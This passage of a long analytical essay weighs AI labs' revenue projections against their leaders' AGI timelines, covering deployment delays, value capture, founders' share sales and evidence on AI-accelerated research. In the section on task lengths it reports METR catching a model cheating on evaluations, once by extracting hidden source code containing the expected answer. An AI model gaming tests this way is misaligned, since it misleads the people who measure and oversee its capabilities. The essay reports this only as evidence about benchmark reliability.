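| Amodei's slow case | Mid-2028 | ½ year | 1½ years | 2 years |
| "During this Administration", at the latest | January 2029 | None | 1 year | 1½ years |

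These delays are based on the assumptions that each arrival date is certain and that each projection is a forecast of a world with powerful AI. The delays would be longer if powerful AI were worth more. If each developer's share were $1 trillion, the delays based on Goldman's forecast would be roughly two years longer.

A delay of one to two years is easy to believe. Amodei considered it the most likely range, and large firms already take many months to approve a coding tool that is much less powerful and easier to check than powerful AI would be. The labs would also need time to add computing capacity, so even eager customers might have to wait for data centres. Goldman expects Anthropic's annual spending on computing capacity to rise more than tenfold, to nearly $400 billion in 2030 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Goldman, a lead bank on Anthropic's IPO, sees $685B in revenue*). The claims that place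 powerful AI in 2028 or later are therefore compatible with the latest projections.

Anthropic's website claim requires a delay of three years or more, which is harder to justify. When coding agents became good enough for wide use in late 2025, Anthropic's run rate more than tripled within about three months. Coding is an easy case, since programmers like new tools and can quickly test whether the code works. But a lab doesn't need every kind of customer to adopt AI that quickly. If customers paid a quarter of what the work is worth, which is a guess, AI would have to do 15% of the world's knowledge work for three developers to earn $500 billion each. At the start of 2026, firms employing about a third of US workers were already using some AI. If the rest of the world were similar, AI could reach that 15% by doing roughly half of the knowledge work in such firms, even if no new firms adopted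 it. That would be hard within a year but much easier within three, particularly for an AI that outperforms Nobel Prize winners.

OpenAI would need an even longer delay. If its revenue reaches $350 billion in 2030 and keeps growing by about half each year, its annualized revenue won't reach $500 billion until around the middle of 2031. That is four and a half years after Altman's deadline for AGI at the end of 2026, and close to the longest delay Amodei could imagine. The evidence from coding makes such a long delay unlikely for AI that could do most economically valuable work. A shorter delay would be enough if Altman's AGI is mainly good at making discoveries, since OpenAI would then have much less to sell.

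## Whether AI developers keep only a small part of the value

Powerful AI could arrive when lab leaders predict and spread quickly, yet earn its developers fairly little because customers and other companies keep most of the gain. If a law firm pays a lab $10,000 for work that would otherwise have cost $100,000, the lab's revenue is only a tenth of what the work was worth.

A low revenue projection can be explained by how much value customers keep, or how much goes to the firms between them and the lab, but not by chip makers' earnings, however large. Suppose a customer pays $100 for a legal app built on Claude, the app's maker pays Anthropic $40, and Anthropic spends $20 of that on chips and data centres. The app maker's share reduces Anthropic's revenue to $40, while the spending on chips and data centres reduces only its profit.

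The big cloud companies share in the gain in several ways. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Anthropic computing power, resell Claude and compete with it, and Amazon and Google also own part of the company.

### Amodei's $3 trillion

In his January 2026 essay, Amodei imagined that a country of geniuses might lead AI companies, chip companies and "perhaps downstream application companies" to earn about $3 trillion a year. He gave the arithmetic in a footnote. The world's labour is worth about $60 trillion a year, and a company that supplied labour at 20% of its human cost and had a quarter of the market would earn:

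$60 trillion × 20% × 25% = $3 trillion

Amodei added that demand for labour would almost certainly grow as it became cheaper, which would raise the figure.

The footnote is about one company, but the sentence it supports is about three kinds of company. Adding up their revenues also counts some money twice, because app makers pay labs and labs pay for chips. So it is unclear whether Amodei expected a single lab to earn close to $3 trillion.

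A quarter of the market is also an enormous share. One company would be doing a quarter of the world's paid work, including nursing and bricklaying, which AI can't do without robots. Revenue falls quickly if the price or the share is lower:

| Price, as a share of human cost | 25% of all labour | 10% of all labour | 2% of all labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $7.5tn | $3tn | $600bn |
| 20% | $3tn | $1.2tn | $240bn |
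| 5% | $750bn | $300bn | $60bn |
| 1% | $150bn | $60bn | $12bn |

The smallest figure happens to equal Anthropic's original base case for 2027. Anthropic would reach Goldman's $600 billion for 2030 if it did 2% of the world's work at half the cost of human labor, or 25% of it at 4% of the cost. A very successful product would therefore bring in the same revenue as one that transformed the world economy.

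Some readers objected that $3 trillion in revenue is very little for the technology Amodei describes. Listed technology companies already had combined revenue of about $7 trillion when he wrote the essay, so if he meant the whole AI sector, he was forecasting less than half of that. If he meant one company, its revenue would be about eight times that of Google's parent, Alphabet, which is a lot for a company but still modest for the "country of geniuses" he describes.

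The objection is weaker if Amodei expected most of the gain to go to others, and his numbers suggest he did. In the footnote, customers pay $3 trillion for work that would have cost $15 trillion, so they save $12 trillion. In the same essay, he suggested the economy might grow by 10% to 20% a year. After five years of 10% growth, the world economy would be about $50 trillion larger than after five years of 3% growth, and $3 trillion is 6% of that difference.

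### What Anthropic's margins measure

Anthropic told prospective investors in October 2026 that its gross margin was 85% in the third quarter and its compute margin was more than 40%, Business Standard reported. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after paying to run the models for customers. Compute margin is the share left after paying for all computing power and related infrastructure, including the large part used for training and research.

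The second figure fits the amended prospectus, in which compute costs were 58% of third-quarter revenue, leaving a margin of about 42%. Neither margin subtracts the fees cloud platforms charge for reselling Claude. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic kept 66 cents of each dollar of revenue in the first half of the year after serving costs, partner fees and marketing.

A year earlier it had kept 2 cents by that measure, and only 12 cents after subtracting serving costs alone. If competition had already forced prices down to serving costs, the gross margin would be close to zero.

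Scarce computing power probably explains some of the improvement. Anthropic says customers have consistently wanted more than it could supply, and a seller in that position has little reason to cut prices. But its own suppliers can charge more too. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* reports that in the third quarter Anthropic used $5 billion of capacity under short-term contracts, which cost much more than its long-term deals. Its use of this capacity was one of the main reasons it returned to an operating loss.

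Gross margin depends on a lab's price and costs, not on how much the customer benefits, so a lab with an 85% margin may still keep little of the value it creates. If a task costs the lab 15 cents to serve, sells for $1 and saves the customer $10, the lab's gross margin is 85%, but the customer keeps $9 of the $10 saving.

### What pushes prices down

Competition from rival labs is the most obvious threat to prices. Meta claims its new model, Muse Wonder, matches ChatGPT and Claude at coding and at financial and legal questions. Jung In Yun of Fibonacci Asset Management told Bloomberg that prices could fall further as competition intensifies, so strong growth in usage might not bring equally strong growth in revenue.

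Large customers can also bargain. Anthropic's five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. The company warned that some large customers could spend less or leave.

Labs also compete with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Several firms can sell access to the same model, so its price tends towards the cost of the computing. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best models by about three months on average. If that gap persisted, a lab could charge a premium for any given capability for only about three months. However, the estimate is more than a year old and compares test scores, while a bank choosing a coding agent also cares about security, support and how well the agent works with its old software.

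Copying may help followers keep up with the leading developers. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* describes distillation, in which developers train their own systems on the outputs of another company's model. Developers pay for those outputs, so Anthropic earns money from a practice that helps its competitors catch up. Anthropic has been trying to limit distillation. Its amended prospectus gave no further detail on how much revenue is involved.

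The price of a fixed level of capability has fallen fast. Epoch AI estimated in March 2025 that it was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the test. More recently, Anthropic said that Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, cost about 40% less per task than Opus 5, and that Fable 5.1 cost about 25% less for typical workloads than Fable 5. Both reductions came from a combination of lower prices and greater efficiency, and Anthropic said it had preserved its margins.

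A lab's revenue doesn't have to fall with these prices, because customers move to better models and give them more to do. Without price cuts and discounts, Anthropic's revenue would have grown by 52% in the third quarter of 2026 instead of 47%, still far less than in the second quarter. Lower prices therefore explain very little of the slowdown, but the September price cuts applied for only part of the quarter and could have a larger effect later.

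### Cloud computing and the Cournot model

Amodei told Patel that he expects only three or four large AI developers, as in cloud computing, because entering the market is so expensive. A newcomer would need perhaps $100 billion and a great deal of expertise, and its entry would lower the profits that attracted it. He said cloud companies' margins are "not astronomical, but they're not zero". He expected AI developers to do somewhat better because Claude, GPT and Gemini have different styles and are good at different kinds of coding, whereas cloud services are much alike.

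He based this on the Cournot model, a standard account of competition between a few firms. Each firm chooses how much to sell, assuming its rivals' sales stay fixed, and the price settles at the level where customers buy the total. A firm holds back some output because selling more lowers the price of everything it sells. With more firms, each holds back less, because more of the revenue lost to a lower price is its rivals'.

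Suppose the price is 100 minus the total quantity sold, each unit costs 10 to supply, and there are n identical firms. (The numbers are invented.) The model then gives:

price = (100 + 10n) ÷ (n + 1)

sellers' share of the total gain = 2 ÷ (n + 2)

The total gain is the sellers' profit, before subtracting fixed costs such as training, plus what customers gain by paying less than the product is worth to them.

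| Firms | Price | Gross margin | Sellers' combined share of the gain | Revenue per firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 | 82% | 67% | 2,475 |
| 3 | 32.5 | 69% | 40% | 731 |
| 4 | 28 | 64% | 33% | 504 |
| 10 | 18.2 | 45% | 17% | 149 |

With three or four firms, developers together keep a third or more of the gain, so if the AI market turns out this way, low value capture is a poor explanation for low revenue projections. Increasing the number of firms from three to ten cuts each firm's revenue by four fifths.

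The economic model fits AI as long as computing power is scarce. Labs order capacity a year or more ahead, so they can't suddenly serve everyone. But if every lab had spare chips and customers saw no difference between the labs' AI models, any lab could win the whole market by charging slightly less than the others. Two firms would then be enough to drive the price down to cost. Amodei's argument therefore depends on computing power staying scarce or the labs' AI models staying different.

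A lab could keep more of the gain by charging according to what its answers are worth. Amodei contrasted telling someone to restart a computer, which might be worth from a few cents to a dollar, with telling a drug company how to rearrange a molecule, which could be worth tens of millions of dollars. He expected some developers to try charging for results, or by the hour, as employees are paid. Charging by value would work best for a lab whose model was the only one that could work out how to rearrange the molecule. If three labs had models that could do it, the drug company could seek a lower price by asking them for bids.

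### Patel's doubt about lasting profits

Patel pointed out that AI already had three leading firms and that they were losing money. In reply, Amodei gave the example of a model that costs $1 billion to train and $1 billion to run, and earns $4 billion, for a profit of $2 billion. The company still loses money because it is already spending $10 billion on the next model. He expected profits once training costs stopped growing so fast.

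Patel replied that if a lab stopped training new models, it would make a profit for perhaps two months. After that, it would no longer have the best model, and a lab's margin depends on how much worse the alternatives are. On this view, labs can earn good profits only while they keep making progress. Amodei disagreed and cited cloud computing as a counterexample.

That comparison has a weakness, because Amazon's data centres have no equivalent of open-weight models, which anyone can download for free. If progress stopped, these models would presumably catch up with closed ones within months, and customers would have little reason to pay more for a closed model. They would still need chips to run the open models, so whoever owned the chips might keep the profit that the labs lost. A lab with long contracts for cheap computing capacity could benefit, but it would earn that profit more from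 renting out computing power than from developing AI.

Amodei also suggested that margins could disappear if AI can build AI, because the ability to produce good models could then spread to everyone. He thought this would remove every company's advantage, not only the labs', and that it would happen long after the country of geniuses arrives. Patel thought the advantage in AI research might be among the first to disappear, because research depends heavily on raw intelligence, which AGI would make abundant, and because new methods already spread quickly between labs. thezvi interpreted the prospectus to mean that Anthropic loses to its rivals unless it uses AI to build better AI, which also suggests that a lab's position depends on staying ahead.

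Patel's doubt applies mainly to profits after progress ends. It does little to explain a low revenue projection for 2028, when a lab that had just built powerful AI would have something its competitors lacked, at least for a while.

### Nordhaus's estimate

The economist William Nordhaus estimated in *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004) that innovators in US businesses outside farming kept about 2.2% of the benefit of new technology between 1948 and 2001. Nearly all the rest went to consumers, mostly through lower prices.

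Nordhaus's 2.2% figure is weak evidence about AI labs' revenue, though people often cite it to argue that labs will also keep very little of the value they create. He measured profits above a normal return, whereas a lab's revenue also has to cover chips, salaries and research. If such profits were a quarter of a lab's revenue, a lab that kept 2.2% of the gain as profit would collect about 9% of the gain as revenue. His figure is also an average over the whole economy and half a century, including innovations that competitors copied at once and others whose patents ran out long ago. A few firms selling something scarce could keep far more over the several years that the projections cover.

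Epoch AI used a similar proportion in a rough calculation about OpenAI in 2025. It supposed that existing and near-term products could make people 10% more productive at work that can be done remotely, and it valued that work at about a fifth of the $110 trillion world economy. The gain would be $2.2 trillion a year. If OpenAI captured 10% of that gain, its revenue would be $220 billion. Epoch AI called these numbers speculative but also mentioned an estimate that users' gains from AI, beyond what they pay, are about ten times AI revenue.

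### How small the share would have to be

Powerful AI should raise output by much more than 10%. If it doubled the output of half the world's remote work, the gain would be $11 trillion a year. The table shows what share of that gain each projection for Anthropic represents, and what the industry's share would be if three developers each earned that amount.

| Projection for Anthropic | Revenue | Anthropic's share of the gain | Three developers' share |
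|---|---|---|---|
| 2027, base case from early 2025 | $12bn | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 2027, best case from early 2025 | $34.5bn | 0.3% | 0.9% |
| 2028, best case from Nov 2025 | $70bn | 0.6% | 1.9% |
| 2028, from Aug 2026 | $195bn | 1.8% | 5.3% |
| 2030, Goldman Sachs | $600bn to $685bn | 5.5% to 6.2% | 16% to 19% |

Low value capture can explain the projections of early 2025 only if AI developers as a group received less than 1% of the gain, and 10% is already a cautious assumption. If deployment started slowly, the gain would be smaller in the first years and the developers' share wouldn't have to be so low, but then slow deployment would be the main explanation.

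The projection for 2028 implies that AI developers keep about 5% of the value, which is low but believable. Goldman forecasts that Anthropic will earn so much by 2030 that developers would have to keep an unusually large share or create an even larger gain. That leaves no revenue shortfall to explain by low value capture. In the most extreme scenario from Anthropic's own economists, AI does nearly a third of the economy's work and GDP is 32% larger by 2030, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). If this refers to the US economy, which produces roughly $30 trillion a year, the gain is about $10 trillion. Goldman and OpenAI expect the two labs to earn roughly $1 trillion that year from customers worldwide, or about a tenth of that gain.

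In the same scenario, labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. Since 45% of 132 is about 59, workers as a group would earn about as much as before, and owners of capital would receive the whole gain. They would include the owners of the labs, but also those of chip makers, cloud companies and every firm that replaced employees with AI and kept the savings.

A small share is a less convincing explanation for slowing growth. If a lab always receives 5% of the value it creates, its revenue grows as fast as that value. For revenue to grow only 1.8 times a year while the value triples, the lab's share would have to shrink by 40% every year, for example from 10% to about 2% in three years. Competition and open-weight models could shrink it that fast, and a yearly price cut as deep as the one Anthropic announced for Opus 5.5 would be enough if customers didn't switch to more valuable tasks.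 But Anthropic's margins have risen sharply since early 2025, and no published account of the projections mentions a collapse in prices.

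## Whether the timeline claims are exaggerated

If the leaders' dates are too early, that alone would explain the modest projections, because a lab that won't have powerful AI in 2027 would have no revenue from it to forecast that year.

"Exaggerated" can mean three things. Leaders may give dates they don't believe because the dates help their companies. They may believe the dates and be wrong. Or they may use "AGI" for something much less capable than the word suggests, so that a date could be right and still imply little about revenue. The table shows what we would expect in each case from people inside a lab who know the truth.

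| Version | Private forecasts | Spending on compute | Leaders' own shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| They don't believe their dates | No powerful AI by the stated date | Only what ordinary sales require | Sell as many as they can |
| They believe them and are wrong | Powerful AI likely by the stated date | As much as the company can safely afford | Keep most of them |
| They use "AGI" loosely | Strong sales of products like today's | In line with sales | No clear prediction |

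A leader's claim can also fall between an outright lie and a sincere belief, as when someone privately gives powerful AI a 25% chance but tells the public "we expect" it. Anthropic may have done this in March 2025, when it wrote "we expect" on its website and "could" in its submission to the White House.

### AGI as a business story

In 2019 the journalist Connie Loizos asked Altman how OpenAI planned to make money. He answered that he had no idea and that the company had never had any revenue. The audience laughed when he said OpenAI had made investors a "soft promise" that it would build a generally intelligent system and then ask the system how to earn them a return.

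The journalist Brian Merchant tells this story in a study for the AI Now Institute, a research group that often criticizes the AI industry. Merchant sees no reason to doubt that Altman meant what he said. He argues that the promise of AGI took the place of a business plan. It attracted investors, helped sell software to companies and drew in researchers whom Google could have paid more. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, advised in a 2015 email that its launch announcement should appeal to the public, because there was "a lot of value to having the public root for us to succeed", and he wanted a longer version for recruits.

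One reply is that the same people made dramatic claims before they had anything to sell. Altman wrote in February 2015, ten months before OpenAI's launch, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. Merchant doesn't think the early date rules out a commercial motive. Google dominated commercial AI at the time, and warnings about dangerous AI helped anyone who promised to build it safely. In May 2015, Altman emailed Musk that if somebody was going to develop AI, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first.

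The email fits Merchant's account, but someone who truly feared the technology could also have written it. Merchant's history shows that the AGI story was useful to OpenAI. It is much weaker evidence that Altman or Musk disbelieved the story, and the 2019 answer suggests that Altman believed it rather too easily.

Anthropic has less need for claims that AGI is near than OpenAI did in 2019, because it can show investors an $81 billion revenue run rate. But it still benefits from such claims, because investors who valued the company at $1.8 trillion were paying for far more than its present sales.

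### Statements that could hurt the speaker

Some of the leaders' statements appear bad for business. In September 2026, two months before Anthropic sold shares to the public, Amodei called for the industry to slow down. But it is unclear whether this shows sincerity, because warning that a product may be too powerful also advertises it.

Comparing Anthropic's public and private statements is more useful. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal but had not doubled the pace. METR read the private version. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, Anthropic's central estimate there was a speedup of just below a factor of two, and the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of the private version's indicators.

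On this question, Anthropic publicly claimed slightly less progress than it believed it had made. A company exaggerating to impress investors would have claimed more. But Anthropic may have had a reason to understate its progress, because its safety policy sets thresholds for automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that models from mid-July had plausibly already crossed the early-warning threshold, and a company that close to its own limit may prefer a modest description. Anthropic also thought its private estimate was more likely too high than too low.

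The labs' compute orders are also evidence that their leaders aren't being outright insincere about their timelines, but only weak evidence, because Anthropic would need most of that capacity for ordinary growth.

### The founders' share sales

Anthropic's seven co-founders each sold 3,378,378 shares in the November offering for about $280 million, according to Novaknown's *Anthropic's Founders Locked In $280 Million Each Before Trading Opened* (2026). Five days after trading began, the shares closed at $81.91, below the offer price of $83 and 27% below the $111.50 at which trading had opened. Tangermann suggested in *Anthropic Founders Are Cashing Out While the Stock Tanks* (2026) that the founders had seen trouble coming, though he granted that nobody can determine their motives.

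Together the founders sold only about 1.3% of their stake, which was worth nearly $150 billion, for $1.96 billion. Before the sale, Freedom Bunker had estimated each founder's stake at only about $14 billion, but even on that figure each sold less than 2%. The shares then fell another 8% on 25 November, to around $75. The drop from the first day's closing price of $97.17 reduced the value of the founders' remaining shares by more than $25 billion.

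A founder who thought the share price depended on a false story about AGI would have wanted to sell far more, but large sales by insiders would have alarmed buyers, and the founders had agreed to hold most of their remaining shares for up to a year. All seven sold exactly the same number, probably by joint arrangement, so we can infer little from the amount about what any one of them believes. Even a founder who fully believed Amodei's dates would be sensible to turn 1% of their wealth into cash.

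The founders' next share sales will be a better test. Tangermann reported that they may sell up to 29% of their holdings after Anthropic publishes its first-quarter earnings. Selling that much would be good evidence that they thought the shares were overvalued. They could think so and still expect AGI, for instance if they doubted that Anthropic would keep much of the revenue.

### Predictions that have come due

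If leaders habitually announce things too early, their dates for AGI deserve a discount, whether or not they are sincere.

| Prediction | Due | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, Apr 2024: AI smarter than the smartest human, "probably" | 2025, or Apr 2026 | Missed by any ordinary reading |
| Altman, Jan 2025: the first AI agents may "join the workforce" and materially change companies' output | End of 2025 | Partly met |
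| Amodei, early 2025: AI writes 90% of code | Jun to Sep 2025 | Missed, in Greenblatt's judgement |
| Amodei, Oct 2025: Anthropic's tenfold annual growth won't last long | 2026 | Too low; run rate grew ninefold in ten months |
| Altman, Aug 2026: a system he would call AGI | End of 2026 | Still open in early December |
| Anthropic, Mar 2025: powerful AI | Early 2027 | Still open |

Amodei's 90% prediction covered all code, and he said AI might be writing "essentially all of the code" by about March 2026. Redwood Research concluded in an autumn 2025 post that the 90% prediction had not come true, though it called the situation somewhat complicated. Greenblatt also thought the share of code written by AI was a poor thing to predict. By then, AI was probably writing most of the code that Anthropic's staff committed, but staff said it sped up their work by only 20% to 40%. A forecast about lines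 of code can come true without much effect on what a company produces or what customers will pay.

Altman's prediction is harder to judge because he said "may". Coding agents became good enough for wide use in late 2025, so some agents arguably joined the workforce. But only 17.3% of US businesses were using any AI that November, too few for agents to have changed the output of companies in general.

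The leaders have therefore tended to predict new capabilities too early. But Amodei underestimated Anthropic's sales, which investors care about most. He seems more like a technology optimist who is careful about money than someone who inflates every number.

### The argument that they are mistaken

The best-known critics mostly say the leaders are wrong about the technology. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for years, wrote in 2023 that a large language model "is an off-ramp" on the highway to human-level AI. He argues that a system trained mainly on text doesn't learn enough about how the physical world works to plan in it. LeCun has since founded a company that is trying a different approach, so he too has a commercial interest in the debate. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, argues that large language models fail unpredictably when a problem is unlike their training data. His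 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* appeared in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT was released.

Progress since then has been much faster than that title suggested. LeCun's objection is also weak against Anthropic's definition, because powerful AI would work through a computer. Marcus's complaint about reliability is harder to dismiss. On 2 November 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis published a test of long, realistic tasks in 11 fields, including finance, law and chip design. Claude Opus 5.5 came first, completing 12% of the tasks, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, a Turkish report. Every model scored zero in law, and all but one scored zero in finance.

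Safety filters lowered some of the scores by blocking work in fields such as cybersecurity, and SemiAnalysis presumably wanted a test that left room for improvement. But an AI that could do most economically valuable work should pass more than an eighth of these tasks. By OpenAI's official definition, AGI was still some way off two months before Altman's deadline.

### How fast AI is speeding up AI research

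Most arguments for AGI within two or three years assume that AI will accelerate its own development. In August 2026, Anthropic said that AI had not yet doubled the company's pace of development. But on 5 November, after 11 weeks of examining Anthropic's data and interviewing its staff, METR reported that benchmark scores for the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI and saw no significant bottleneck that would stop the acceleration from continuing.

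This is the most important evidence to appear since October, but it has serious limits. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that the estimate varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if it includes other labs' models. Much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders can't check the most important parts because Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster (quoted in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

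Anthropic's staff reported being about 12 times as productive with its best internal model as they would be without AI. But progress had only doubled, and if AI caused 80% of the increase, AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast. That is close to a Redwood Research post's estimate that engineers working ten times faster would speed up progress by around 70%. Individual researchers can therefore become far more productive while the company's progress speeds up only moderately, and people still direct the work.

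OpenAI's figures are less dramatic. Its *Research acceleration* reports that its agents' success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight hours. By OpenAI's internal measure, its models have improved by 16.4 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index since August 2025, only about a sixth faster than Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year for frontier models since late 2024. The main ideas behind OpenAI's newest models still came mostly from people, according to a Russian report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

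### Task lengths and real work

METR's task-length trend, the measurement forecasters quote most often, has become less reliable as models have improved. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested in the same way. In one case, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's measured task length depended heavily on how METR treated cheating attempts.

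*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, updates the measurements with much longer tasks and some that require judgement. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models are weaker where success is hard to check. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

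In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares METR-based forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work, where tasks are messier than those in benchmarks. The length of task that OpenAI's agents could handle at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied, and Naam thinks the gap is widening.

Naam's data is also biased, because as agents improve, researchers give them harder work, which holds down the success rate. OpenAI warns that the mix of tasks may have changed. He also had little data from Anthropic, where METR found the clearest acceleration. But work inside companies is a better guide to revenue than benchmarks are, since customers pay for help with messy assignments. His evidence is therefore a good reason to expect sales to lag behind the headline trends.

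Customers may nevertheless pay a great deal for AI that is far from AGI. In October, OpenAI's median researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices, or $600,000 over 250 working days. If a million people at other companies used agents as heavily and their employers paid list prices, the labs would take in $600 billion a year, about what Goldman expects Anthropic alone to earn in 2030. However, few employers would pay that much for an ordinary office worker's use of agents, and OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own.

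### Outside forecasts

Independent forecasters also disagree about when AGI will come, and several have changed their minds. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the AI Futures Project's dates had barely moved. In November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless the industry deliberately slowed down. Such an AI would be so good that the leading lab would rather dismiss all its human researchers than do without it. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

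In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi writes that Lifland's own median estimate for when the superhuman researcher would arrive had been around 2030. thezvi put the chance of it arriving in 2027 somewhat below 50% and thought some people were overreacting to METR's report.

Other forecasters also underestimated this year's progress. Cotra (2026) writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she guessed in January that AI would be able to do software tasks that take people about 24 hours by December. METR's estimate for a model released weeks later was already about 12 hours, with a wide margin of error, and by March she considered her forecasts much too conservative. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

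Amodei gives even odds that powerful AI will arrive between early 2027 and early 2029, and some forecasters who have no model to sell now give similar estimates. That makes it harder to argue that only someone selling AI would give such dates. But Lifland and his colleagues named METR's report as the biggest single influence on their new forecast, and METR relied on data that Anthropic supplied and largely redacted. Their agreement with Amodei is therefore less independent than it looks. Their median also moved three years in three months, so it could move back.

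### When "AGI" promises little

OpenAI makes the loosest claims. At the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, Brockman said that people might look back and decide AGI had arrived around then, and "I think it might be about this model", according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*. Astra had scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzles that tests how efficiently AI learns new skills. But it scored 62.7% with the neutral software that the puzzles' makers use to compare models, and they cautioned that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

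OpenAI's revenue run rate was about $50 billion at the end of both September and November. If Astra is AGI in Brockman's sense, then customers as a whole were spending no more two months after AGI arrived than they were before. A modest revenue projection would be consistent with that kind of AGI.

Anthropic can't use this defence because its definition of powerful AI is too detailed. If it began selling access to a "country of geniuses", two months of flat sales afterwards would be very hard to explain.

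### What a modest projection shows about sincerity

A modest revenue projection can undermine a particular statement, as Anthropic's $12 billion base case for 2027 undermined the prediction on its website. It can also show that a lab isn't planning its finances as if AGI were certain.

A modest revenue projection is much weaker evidence that a leader is lying, because sincere leaders publish modest projections too. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a chief executive is equally likely to be sincere or insincere about the date of AGI, and an insincere one would show investors a modest projection 95% of the time. If legal risk, slow customers and limited compute would lead a sincere one to do the same 80% of the time, seeing the projection raises the probability of insincerity only from 50% to 54%. If a sincere one would do so just 30% of the time, the probability rises to 76%. The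 result depends on how good the innocent explanations are, and they are much better when the predicted date for AGI is 2028 or later than when it is early 2027.

Large projections don't prove sincerity either. A chief executive who privately expected no AGI would still want investors to believe a projection of $600 billion in revenue, and sales of coding tools could make that figure credible. Private documents would be much better evidence than projections of any size. The confidential version of Anthropic's August report is the closest outsiders have come to such evidence, and it gives the company's view of its research speed but no date for powerful AI or estimate of what customers would pay for it.
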